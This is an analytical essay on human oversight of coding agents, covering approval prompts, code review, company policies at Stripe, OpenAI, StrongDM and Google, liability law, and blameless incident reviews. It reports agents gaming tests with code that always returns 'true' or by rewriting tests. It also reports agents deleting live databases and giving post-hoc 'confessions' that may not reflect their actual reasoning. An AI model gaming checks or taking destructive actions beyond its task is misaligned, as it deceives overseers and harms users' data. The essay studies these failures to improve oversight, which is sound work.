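Expecting to answer for a decision can make people try harder, which helps if they were missing errors through lack of effort. It helps much less if they lack the time, information or understanding to find the errors.

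In Beck and colleagues' experiment, how often workers caught errors depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong part of the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules appeared on every screen. The bonus gave workers a reason to reread the rules but could not make the rules easier to apply.

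Programmers run into a similar limit. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent and recorded their eye movements and actions. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that still passed the automated checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it.

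More accountability might have led the first group to run another test, but the people who misread the evidence had already looked at it and were confident they had done enough. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard about both kinds of lapse. One person knew they skipped checks and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said they might not even notice skipping checks when busy.

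Clearer displays don't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people used a record of the steps taken by a computer-operating agent to check its work, and they missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.

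The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described difficulty reviewing agent-written code, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut misses silent defects like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but it is easy to defend afterwards because an engineer can show a manager that the tests passed. Accountability could therefore encourage engineers to rely on tests even when they know the tests don't cover much.

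### Bainbridge's irony

In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work takes away the experience its supervisors need when the automation fails, according to a summary by Dissanayake and colleagues. Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation". The better the automation works, the less practice its supervisors get, as with the junior pilots of Air France 447, and supervisors can't make up for that lack of practice by trying harder during a review.

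Suppose the engineer at the shop used to write the code that calculates tax by hand, and learned from doing so that orders from schools are exempt and that refunds must reverse the tax. After a year of approving an agent's changes, they may no longer remember either rule. A new engineer may never learn them. If the agent then breaks the exemption for schools, a manager can hold either engineer accountable for missing the error, even though both may have read every line.

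Developers are aware of this. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting how much autonomy coding agents have, surveyed 21 experienced users of such agents. Thirteen named subtle bugs that pass review among their leading concerns, and twelve named the erosion of their own understanding of the code. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that generating everything with AI was making their coding skills "rusty". These are worries rather than measurements of lost skill, but an engineer who understands less of the code will probably let more subtle bugs through.

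Blame may make engineers more careful, but how much of their understanding they keep depends on how they respond to it. Those who read more diffs may keep some, while those who write the important code themselves will keep more but lose the time the agent would have saved. If a company punishes engineers for missing errors but also expects them to delegate as much as possible, it demands a skill they have fewer chances to practice.

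### From cockpits to code review

The flight simulation results apply best to permission prompts. The students in Skitka's simulations could have avoided most of their errors by glancing at a gauge, and an engineer can often avoid a bad approval by checking which database a command will run on. When checking is that easy, errors come mostly from a lack of effort, which accountability could plausibly increase. Accountability can't help much if the prompt doesn't show what the command will do.

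These results carry over less well to reviewing a large diff. The students had gauges that were always right, but an engineer has only tests, which may not cover the fault and may have been written by the agent itself. But a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, while a reviewer can take a day over a diff. Accountability can have more effect when people can choose to spend longer, as long as their manager doesn't also punish them for being slow.

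Failures were also far more common in the simulation. The aid went wrong on 12 of 100 events in sessions of little more than an hour, while an engineer may go for weeks without seeing a harmful request, which makes it harder to stay alert. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, because most of the experiments were short. The students expected to answer for their performance soon, but an engineer will probably never have to explain an approval, or may have to only months later.

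Participants in the flight experiments could check the aid more or less closely, but they could not reduce its role or hand it more of the work. Accountable engineers can do either, and they can also arrange for someone else to give approval.

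## How companies decide whether a person must approve agent changes

Usually only the company can decide that nobody has to approve an agent's changes, although an engineer can approve a change without reading it. The company's decision affects blame because a required approval puts someone's name on every change. Without one, managers have to ask who set up the agent, its tests and its permissions to find out who was at fault.

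A company might keep a human approver to catch mistakes, to give auditors or large customers evidence of review, or to give managers someone who can explain a change later. But reviewers have to be paid, finished work has to wait for them, and their review may catch very little.

### How much review catches

In studies of human-written code, only a minority of review comments are about defects, which seems at first to support the skeptics. Farrag and Saber cite Bacchelli and Bird, who sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14% were about defects and 29% suggested improvements to the code. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, by Czerwonka and colleagues, puts possible defects at about 15% of comments.

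These percentages are shares of comments, though, not of bugs. If one of a reviewer's seven comments on the shop's tax fix stops a wrong calculation from reaching customers, only about 14% of the comments were about defects, but the review was well worth doing. Farrag and Saber also cite McIntosh and colleagues, who studied three open-source projects and found more defects after release in the parts where few people had taken part in reviews. Those parts may also have been neglected in other ways, such as being tested too little.

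A person reviewing agent-written code may notice problems that automated tests miss. Nolan reports a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent coding test. The reviewers objected to poor quality, which doesn't always mean that the code would have failed, and newer models may do better. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so has a commercial interest in the result, found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones.

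Review takes up the time of highly paid engineers. Nolan cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Review also adds a delay. In a study by Sadowski and colleagues, 70% of changes were committed within a day of the author sending them out for review. A day's wait matters more when an agent wrote the change in twenty minutes than when the change took a week to write.

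### Unattended agents and human reviewers at Stripe

The payments company Stripe lets its in-house agents, called minions, work unattended and has people review the results. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer typically starts one by tagging it in a chat thread, and the agent then writes the code, runs tests and prepares a pull request without further interaction. If the code looks good, the engineer opens the pull request and asks another engineer to review it. Stripe merges more than 1,300 of these pull requests each week, none containing human-written code, according to the second part of *Minions*. An engineering manager quoted by InfoQ (2026) confirmed that people review all of the code.

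However, Stripe has dropped approval for individual actions, such as running commands, because any damage stays on a machine that the company can easily replace. Each agent works on a separate machine in the company's test environment, without access to real user data, production services or the open internet. On the five-level scale, Stripe's agents run commands at level 5 and merge code at level 3.

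Stripe says it built its own agents partly because its code handles well over $1 trillion in payments a year and has to meet regulatory and compliance obligations. This would also explain why it keeps human reviewers, though Stripe doesn't give it as a reason for that. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires documented approval by authorized parties for changes to production systems. It accepts automated code review, but if a company reviews custom code by hand, someone other than the author has to do it. A company may therefore keep an approver to satisfy an auditor, even if nobody has to read every line.

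The company has published how many pull requests were merged, but not how many its reviewers reject or how many changes later fail, so readers can't tell from its figures how much the reviewers contribute.

### Optional review at OpenAI

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a small team at OpenAI that spent five months building an internal product entirely with Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI sells. Engineers on the team may review pull requests but don't have to. Agents review each other's code, respond to comments and often merge their own changes. They involve a person only when a decision needs judgment.

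Automatic rules make some of the checks that reviewers would have made, such as rejecting code that connects parts of the product in a forbidden way. The agents can also start the application, reproduce a bug, record a video of it and record another after fixing it. When engineers notice a recurring problem, they have Codex write the correction into the documentation or the rules. This setup took time to build. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, but background agents later took over much of that work.

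Lopopolo argues for few checks before merging because agents produce far more than people can read, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces code slowly. A high volume of changes makes delays worse, but how easily a mistake can be corrected depends on what the change does. Lopopolo's team could tolerate mistakes because its users were colleagues and outside testers, unlike those of a team changing how a shop charges tax.

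The team merged about 1,500 pull requests and estimates that this took a tenth of the time writing the code by hand would have taken. The vendor is estimating the benefit of its own product, and it had no comparison team. Lopopolo acknowledges that the product sometimes breaks but gives no failure rate and doesn't say who answers for failures. The post says humans "always remain in the loop", meaning that they set priorities and judge results, but nobody is required to approve a change.

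### StrongDM's ban on human review

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) lists the rules of the AI team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling who can access a company's systems. One rule is "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

The team started with ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that simply returned "true" whatever the input. It then wrote scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase so that agents couldn't rewrite them to fit the code. The software runs through thousands of scenarios an hour against simulated copies of services such as Slack and Jira. The team then estimates

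satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs observed.

This kind of average can hide a serious fault. Suppose the shop tried its tax fix on 10,000 simulated orders and the software failed to charge tax on 50. Satisfaction would be 99.5% whether those 50 were unrelated errors or every order from one state. The simulated services could also be wrong. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that coding agents built them from public documentation. The agents writing the product may therefore share a misunderstanding with the agents that built the simulations.

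Willison, a software developer who visited the three-person team in October 2025, was impressed by its demonstrations but surprised that it was building software to manage user permissions, because he considered security software "the last thing you would expect" from unreviewed AI code. He also questioned the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI vendors charge for. At the earlier model's rate of $60 an hour, $1,000 would pay for nearly 17 hours of human review, although the token budget also covers writing and testing the code.

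At StrongDM, only people decide what the software should do and fix the process that produces it ("intent specification and systems-level correction"). Whoever wrote the specification might have to answer for a failure, but McCarthy doesn't discuss this and gives no defect figures. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the approach "inverts how we assign responsibility for software behavior" and that existing regulation isn't prepared for it.

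### Google's 88%

AI produced 75% of Google's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and engineers had to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's AI lab, DeepMind, reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of AI research but humans remained involved.

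The 88% figure counts changes that a person steered or contributed to, not changes that a person approved. Correcting an agent's plan counts as steering, even if nobody reads the finished code. Approving an agent's work without altering it presumably counts as neither, so the other 12% of changes may all have had a human approver. The figure is better evidence of how often agents still need help, which gives a company a reason to keep people involved even if it doesn't care who gets blamed. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate how much help agents need.

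| Deployment | Rule | Other checks | Reported output | Sells or promotes such tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | A second engineer reviews | Isolated machines, tests | Over 1,300 agent-written pull requests merged a week | No |
| Lopopolo's team at OpenAI | Human review is optional | Agent reviewers, automatic rules | About 1,500 pull requests in five months | Yes |
| StrongDM | No human review | Scenarios, simulated services | Working demonstrations | Yes |
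| Google | Engineers approve | Not specified with the figures | AI produces 75% of new code | Yes |

### Which reasons the companies give

The two teams that dropped required review mainly wanted speed. OpenAI's engineers found that their own capacity to check work had become the bottleneck. Neither team reports having tested its reviewers and found that they caught few problems. Both adopted a strict rule at the start, then worked out what they needed to make it safe. McCarthy describes the decision to write no code by hand as "just a hunch" at first.

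The four cases are consistent with ordinary caution about the consequences of mistakes. The two small teams were building new products, while Stripe and Google kept approval for code that many people already relied on. StrongDM is a partial exception because a mistake in permissions software can expose a customer's data. But these are only four cases, and companies are more likely to publish experiments that went well.

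None of the companies gives blame as a reason for its rule. They may still have considered it, since a manager who keeps a useless approval step to avoid blame would probably call it quality control. These accounts are evidence about company policy and general caution, but they don't show whether any company changed its rule after someone was blamed for an agent's mistake.

### Oversight that people cannot carry out

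In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies can then make matters worse by legitimizing faulty systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. If the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

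Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification before the agency went ahead.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) offers a psychological reason for the problem. In Spatola's research, people came to rely more on systems that simply gave them answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. This can turn oversight into "procedural theater". Spatola, also writing about government, recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after repeated use.

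A software company could run such a test by planting faulty changes among an agent's pull requests, in a copy of the codebase, and counting how many its reviewers stop. If they stop 2%, the company can't honestly present their approval as much of a safeguard. But that result wouldn't justify removing the reviewers and changing nothing else. By Green's argument, when people can't supervise a system, the company should first ask whether it should use the system that way.

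The comparison with government is limited because a company can often try a change on a copy first and reverse it later. A court can't give back the weeks someone spent in jail because of a bad risk score.

Romanchuk and Bondar describe a related problem they call a responsibility vacuum. In Farrag and Saber's summary, a decision occurs although nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to judge it. Suppose the shop's agents open forty pull requests a day and an engineer needs 20 minutes to understand each one. The engineer has the authority to merge the changes but can't understand them all, because that would take more than 13 hours. An AI reviewer can get through all forty but has no authority to approve them. The changes go in with valid approvals, although nobody has really judged whether they are safe.

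Engineers can approve agent changes they aren't able to check properly for months without an incident. If one does occur, the engineer who approved the change may be blamed for a failure they had little control over.

OpenAI's team shows how much code reviewers can face. It produced a million lines across 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines per pull request. At the reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, reviewing everything would mean reading over 2,300 lines per engineer each day, which would take nearly six hours at 400 lines an hour. The team made review optional, which at least avoided meaningless approvals.

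A company could avoid a responsibility vacuum by limiting agents to as many changes as its reviewers can read. Incentives at some large companies discourage such limits. Orosz reports that Meta's managers consider each engineer's token use when comparing performance, and that an engineer who seems to have had little impact looks worse if they also used few tokens. Uber found that its heaviest AI users produced 52% more pull requests, but did not mention product quality in its account of the results.

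### Tests, narrow permissions and rollback

People who favor requiring fewer approvals can reply that other safeguards reduce harm more. In the earlier model, one action in a thousand causes a $10,000 loss, and a $1 review catches 30% of harmful actions. Suppose the company can also undo most damage quickly, which cuts the loss from a harmful action to $500.

| Safeguards | Expected loss per action | Cost of review | Total |
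|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 |
| Review only | $7.00 | $1.00 | $8.00 |
| Rollback only | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Review and rollback | $0.35 | $1.00 | $1.35 |

With rollback in place, review costs a dollar and saves 15 cents, so the company should drop it. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of building the rollback system, but they show that a safeguard worth paying for on its own can become a waste of money once the company has a better one.

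Narrow permissions make harmful actions less likely or impossible. Stripe's minions, for example, can't delete a production database because they have no access to one. Good tests also reduce the number of harmful changes, as long as the agent can't rewrite the tests.

A company could require approval only for changes whose effects it can't undo. If the shop reverses the bad tax fix on Monday, later orders will be correct, but it still hasn't collected the weekend's tax. Nor can it take back a leaked password or an email to every customer. By contrast, Orosz describes a fault on Anthropic's Claude website that erased the first few words customers typed while the page was loading. The company fixed it three days after he complained publicly. Orosz doesn't report whether anyone had approved the faulty change, but requiring approval to prevent such small mistakes is hard to justify.

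Someone still has to choose the permissions, write the test scenarios and decide whether the rollback system is good enough. These people can have the authority and the time to understand their decisions, so they could fill the responsibility vacuum. But the company would have to make clear in advance that they answer for those decisions. Otherwise, after a failure, managers may still blame the engineer who gave the agent its task.

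### What AB 316 and Article 14 require

Neither California's AB 316 nor Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to have a person approve each change a coding agent makes.

Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, or argue that it was unforeseeable or partly someone else's fault. If the shop's agent published customers' addresses, the shop couldn't avoid liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. It could try to put some of the fault on the vendor, but the vendor's terms may stop it from recovering any money.

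AB 316 doesn't make human approval a defense. A company could offer its approval records as evidence of reasonable care, but it could also offer its tests and permission limits. Records showing that a reviewer approved a large change in two seconds might help the plaintiff. AB 316 also doesn't determine which employee a company blames internally. California's labor code generally requires employers to cover losses employees incur doing their jobs, so an engineer there probably has more reason to worry about losing a promotion than about a court judgment.

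Article 14 covers AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Designers must enable people to oversee these systems effectively during use, which includes understanding the systems' limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop the systems. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that the Act lists by use, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as elevators.

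Farrag and Saber point out that the Act doesn't classify coding agents as high-risk. If the shop had an agent build a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool would be high-risk, and a person would have to be able to oversee its rankings. Article 14 still wouldn't require anyone to approve the agent's code, though other parts of the Act would require the finished tool to be tested.

For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires the organization using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is close to the combination missing in a responsibility vacuum. The requirement only partly answers Green's objection, because the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that these people must be able to catch.

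## What blameless incident reviews change

Under existing law, most companies can decide for themselves how much approval a coding agent needs, and an incident gives them a reason to reconsider. Their decision depends partly on how they explain the failure, as in the dispute over Amazon's outage. A blameless incident review is meant to keep a team from attributing the failure to a careless engineer before asking what else went wrong.

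### From aviation to software

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The crash led the US government to create the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

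Anyone in aviation can send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system because it has no power to discipline pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration does, but a rule quoted by NASA (2021) bars it from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. According to a briefing from the reporting system, it received an average of about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. Aviation has changed a great deal since 1976, so the protection from enforcement can't explain all of that growth.

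Safety specialists call the wider idea a just culture. In the psychologist James Reason's version, an organization encourages people to report their mistakes but also makes clear which behavior it won't accept. In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), Reason estimated that only around 10% of actions are culpable, based on general indications from a few aviation organizations.

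John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy applied these ideas to software in a 2012 post, which Kitchen Soap (2013) carries in full. He drew on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's criticism of the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that a company can get rid of human error by removing the people who make errors. At Etsy, engineers who had contributed to an outage described what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. They were still accountable, since they had to explain what happened and help prevent it from happening again.

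### How a review runs

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping large services running, describes how teams decide in advance which events require a review, so nobody has to accuse a colleague to start one. Any loss of data qualifies, so an agent deleting customer records would trigger a review no matter who had approved the deletion. The team records the effects, what people did to limit them, the contributing causes and the follow-up actions. Senior engineers then check whether the explanation goes deep enough and whether the fixes have the right priority, and the team shares the result widely.

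The interviews are harder to standardize. Etsy (2016) published a guide for the people who lead them, with an example adapted from real notes. An engineer called Phil had caused a nine-minute outage and apologized for not paying attention. The group was ready to record "engineer error" and go back to work, but the facilitator asked Phil about the moments before the deployment.

Two colleagues had approved the change. Phil had then waited for the automated tests and checked the results page, which he now put on the big screen. It showed eight failed tests, but Phil had read the number as zero, and so did most people in the room, because the small italic font put slashes through its zeros. Phil's apology was sincere, but it explained the outage poorly, and if the team had accepted it as the explanation, they would have kept the font.

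Etsy chose this example to promote its method, and there isn't a design fault behind every apology. Still, the example shows why the facilitator asks about ordinary work before asking about the mistake. The guide also warns against looking for a single root cause, because people who have already settled on an explanation tend to stop asking questions.

### Whether punishment suppresses reporting

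Allspaw argues for blameless reviews because he thinks punishment starts a cycle. When managers punish an engineer, other engineers trust them less and stop volunteering details. Managers then know less about how people really work, faults stay hidden, and the next incident leads to more punishment. The clearest test of whether punishment discourages reporting comes from aviation, because some countries have changed the consequences people can face for reporting.

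| Change | Effect on reports |
|---|---|
| Netherlands: prosecution of three air traffic controllers after a 1998 incident | Controllers' reports fell by 50% |
| Denmark, 1997: the aviation authority had to reveal what reports contained | Reports in 1998 were half the 1996 number |
| Denmark, 2001: a law made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive | Air traffic control reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 |

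The Dutch figure comes from Moxon in Flight International. The prosecuted controllers had been on duty when a Boeing 767 abandoned its takeoff because another plane was being towed across the runway. The case ended with a finding that they were "not to be devoid of blame", but they were not punished, so the prosecution alone was apparently enough to frighten their colleagues.

The earlier Danish figure comes from Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, and is about publicity more than punishment. The rise after 2001 is the hardest figure to interpret because the same law that protected people who reported also made it illegal not to report, as Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) makes clear. Many of the new reports also described kinds of events that controllers had not reported before. Losses of separation,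 in which two aircraft get closer than the rules allow, are a better comparison. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, reports of these rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, about a threefold increase, while reports overall rose 65-fold. Part of the threefold increase may be due to the new duty to report.

The Danish reports also revealed many cases in which a plane or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, so the authority began a safety campaign in late 2002. In Christensen's figures, such incidents in private flying rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The fall may have come from pilots tiring of reporting them, but total reports still averaged about 3,700 a year, so pilots had not stopped using the system.

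Amy Edmondson's 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes in detail, examined drug errors in eight hospital units. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their units. Well-led units had more detected errors, the opposite of what Edmondson expected. The rate of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and had a correlation of 0.74 with how well staff rated their nurse manager's coaching.

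Edmondson's explanation was that staff in open units were more willing to report errors. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that the charts also revealed. If the better-led units had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. A second researcher, who had not seen the data, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking largely matched the error rates.

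The study is weaker evidence about punishment. Units that disagreed more with the survey statement "If you make a mistake in this unit it is held against you" tended to have more detected errors, but the correlation of 0.44 was not significant with only eight units. Edmondson also could not separate how many errors people made from how many were detected. Later studies often show the opposite pattern. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals*, a review, reports that four of six studies linked positive safety attitudes to fewer medication errors. Both patterns could be real if open teams make fewer mistakes but report a larger share of them.

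If a company sets agents' autonomy by counting incidents, a team that reports every near miss will look worse than a team that reports nothing. A manager who restricts agents wherever the count is high would then restrict the agents whose supervisors report most honestly, and teach other teams not to report incidents.

Removing punishment is also only part of what gets people to report errors. In the survey of about 6,000 hospital staff in *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, a non-punitive response to error had a correlation of just 0.12 with how often people said events were reported, compared with 0.38 for feedback about errors. One nurse interviewed for *A Qualitative Exploration of the Perspectives on Medication Error Among Healthcare Professionals* had reported an error once or twice and never learned what the administration did about it. The reasons for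 silence that Hudson gives in *Drawing the Line* include looking unprofessional and bringing news that people in authority don't want. An engineer who reports that an agent nearly deleted something, and sees no change in its permissions, may not report the next incident.

Google says its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but the chapter that makes this claim gives no figures. The hospital and aviation evidence covers whether people disclose mistakes, not how much control they later gave to a machine.

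### One incident, written up twice

Suppose the shop's agent is clearing out test orders before a sale. It asks an engineer for permission to run a cleanup script, the engineer approves, and the script deletes 3,800 real orders from the live database. The previous night's backup restores most of them, but 212 orders from that day are gone. The shop's first review is short:

> At 4:10 p.m. on Tuesday, an engineer approved a script without opening it. The script deleted 3,800 customer orders, and the team could not recover 212 of them. The engineer should have reviewed the script more carefully. The team has reminded everyone to read scripts before approving them.

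A second review of the same afternoon starts from different questions:

> The agent could delete records because in March the team let it use the deployment account to update the database's structure during releases, and that account can also delete records. Nobody asked whether the agent needed to. The action looked reasonable because the engineer had approved the same script about forty times that month, always on the test database. That morning a colleague had pointed a shared settings file at the live database to look into a complaint, and the prompt showed the script's name but not the database. Nobody could undo the deletion because the script erases records at once and the shop makes backups only at night.

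The first review is accurate, but its advice would not have prevented the loss. The database's address was in the settings file, so an engineer who read every line of the script would have seen nothing unusual. The two reviews also lead to different decisions about autonomy.

| | After the first review | After the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Commands on the test database | A person approves each one and should read it | Auto-approval |
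| Deleting live records | Same permission, same prompt | The agent can't do it; a person can, after seeing the database's name and the number of records |
| Undoing a deletion | Only from the nightly backup | Deleted orders stay recoverable for a week |

If the managers were angry, they might go further after the first review and turn off auto-approval for everything. The agent would formally have less autonomy, and the engineers would have more prompts to click through. After the second review, the agent loses autonomy over live data but gains some on the test database, where a mistake does little harm.

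An invented incident can easily be made to favor the second review. In a real one, the prompt might have named the live database in capital letters and the engineer might have approved the action anyway. In a blameless review, the reviewers should record that too, and then check what the previous forty prompts looked like.

### Hochstein on being more careful

In *Caveat promptor*, published on Surfing Complexity in October 2025, Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, explained why the first review's reminder is unlikely to work. His argument rests on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, which holds that people can do a task faster or more thoroughly, but not both.

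Coding agents produce plausible code that is sometimes wrong, so a person has to check it, and the more an agent writes, the longer this takes. Engineers use agents to save time, and they would save none if reviewing the code took as long as writing it. They therefore learn where an agent tends to go wrong, look hardest there, and skim the rest. This is sensible and works most of the time. Eventually a fault appears in a part they skimmed, and a manager reminds everyone that agents make mistakes. But the engineers still have the same amount of code to review and the same deadlines, so they go back to skimming.

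The earlier model of an approval supports the same conclusion. A reminder can change behavior only if engineers hear it as a threat, because it doesn't make review quicker or help them catch more problems. It then works by raising the penalty they expect, with all the side effects of doing so.

Hochstein offers no data, and the claim that reminders "will do nothing" for reliability is probably too strong, since people may well take more care for a week. But in Skitka's flight simulations, an instruction to verify the aid's directives had no detectable effect, which supports Hochstein's view. A manager who wants more thorough reviews has to accept fewer finished changes or give the agent less to write.

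### Logs in place of interviews

Etsy's facilitator could ask Phil what he had seen on the screen. A reviewer can ask an agent the same question, but its answer, like the PocketOS agent's "confession," may not describe what produced the action.

People still find these answers persuasive. TechSpot called the PocketOS agent's statement "the model's own postmortem" and wrote that it "made clear" the agent had acted on guesses. Logs could confirm that the agent ran no check before deleting the volume, but not that it was guessing. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one. The Russian headline quotes the agent as saying that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. This admission resembles Phil's apology, except that Phil had a reputation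 to lose by making it. Antipov draws a more useful lesson about the consequences of unlimited permissions.

A good log gives reviewers more information. *The flight recorder* (ArunBlobeater, 2026) describes one kept by AgentDBA, a tool that runs agents on databases. For each decision, it records who made it, the reason given, the result and how long it took. The command and its result are evidence of what happened, but the reason is text that the agent wrote. A reason written before the damage is still better evidence than one written afterwards, because knowledge of the outcome can't have shaped it.

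Reviewers can also rerun the incident with an agent, which they can't do with Phil. The shop could put the same agent in a copy of its systems, give it the same task fifty times, and count how often it tries to delete live orders. It could then add the database's name to the agent's instructions and repeat the test. Comparing the counts would give better evidence about the cause than any confession, provided the vendor hasn't changed the model since the incident.

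But logs can't replace interviews with the people involved. A log of Phil's outage would have shown eight failed tests followed by a deployment, which looks reckless. Showing that it wasn't took Phil's account and a room full of people squinting at a screen. To understand the shop's lost orders, someone still has to ask the engineer what the prompt looked like, and ask whoever shared the deployment account in March what they were trying to do.

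The published reviews of agent incidents from 2026 understandably fall short of this standard. In a post about PocketOS's loss, Crane blamed "systemic failures", as a blameless review might, but found them all at two vendors. Crane published the post about thirty hours after the deletion, while still restoring service to customers (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). In its own account, Railway did examine why nobody could undo the deletion, and it then made deletions through its API reversible. Alexey Grigorev, whose loss Nolan reported, blamed his own overreliance on the agent. Amazon's internal review of the Cost Explorer outage might be more thorough, but it isn't public.

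### Negligence, quiet punishment and the agent as culprit

Critics of blameless reviews worry that they protect people who deserve blame. Reason shared this worry and wrote in his foreword that "no-blame" cultures failed to confront people who knowingly and repeatedly took dangerous risks, and that they had no proper way to tell culpable acts from honest mistakes. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems*, under the subheading "Fault isn't a four letter word," makes a similar complaint about software teams.

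Aviation's protections have limits for this reason. Denmark gives immunity only to people who report within 72 hours, and the immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), investigators at the country's air traffic service will also give managers a name in cases of gross negligence or doubtful competence. Under Google's more generous version, reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. That assumption seems right for the engineer who approved the cleanup script, but it would be wrong for one who borrowed a colleague's login to get around a rule requiring a second approver.

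A team could write down that difference before anything goes wrong, but it would need to be honest about which rules it expects people to follow. The Global Aviation Information Network distinguishes "red light" rules, which nobody may break, from "yellow light" rules, which managers expect people to break and only enforce after an accident. "Read every command before approving it" is a yellow light rule in any team that also expects forty merged changes a day. If one engineer is punished for breaking it, the others, who break it too, learn only that they were luckier.

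Managers can also punish people without calling it punishment. An engineer named in two reviews may be passed over for promotion, and nobody has to say why. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem* says blamelessness is easy to agree with and hard to practice. Denmark made it an offense to reveal who filed a report, but a software team can't hide who approved a change when the repository displays it. Even in Denmark, the employer may retrain or decertify an air traffic controller for safety reasons, and the controller may not feel much difference between that and a penalty.

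Public rewards may be more convincing than promises. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, a Google engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. The founders and thousands of employees applauded, and he received two bonuses from colleagues. He had fixed the problem quickly, though, so the story is weaker evidence of how Google treats someone who freezes. A company could check whether its reviews are really blameless by comparing the later promotion rates of people named in them with those of their peers.

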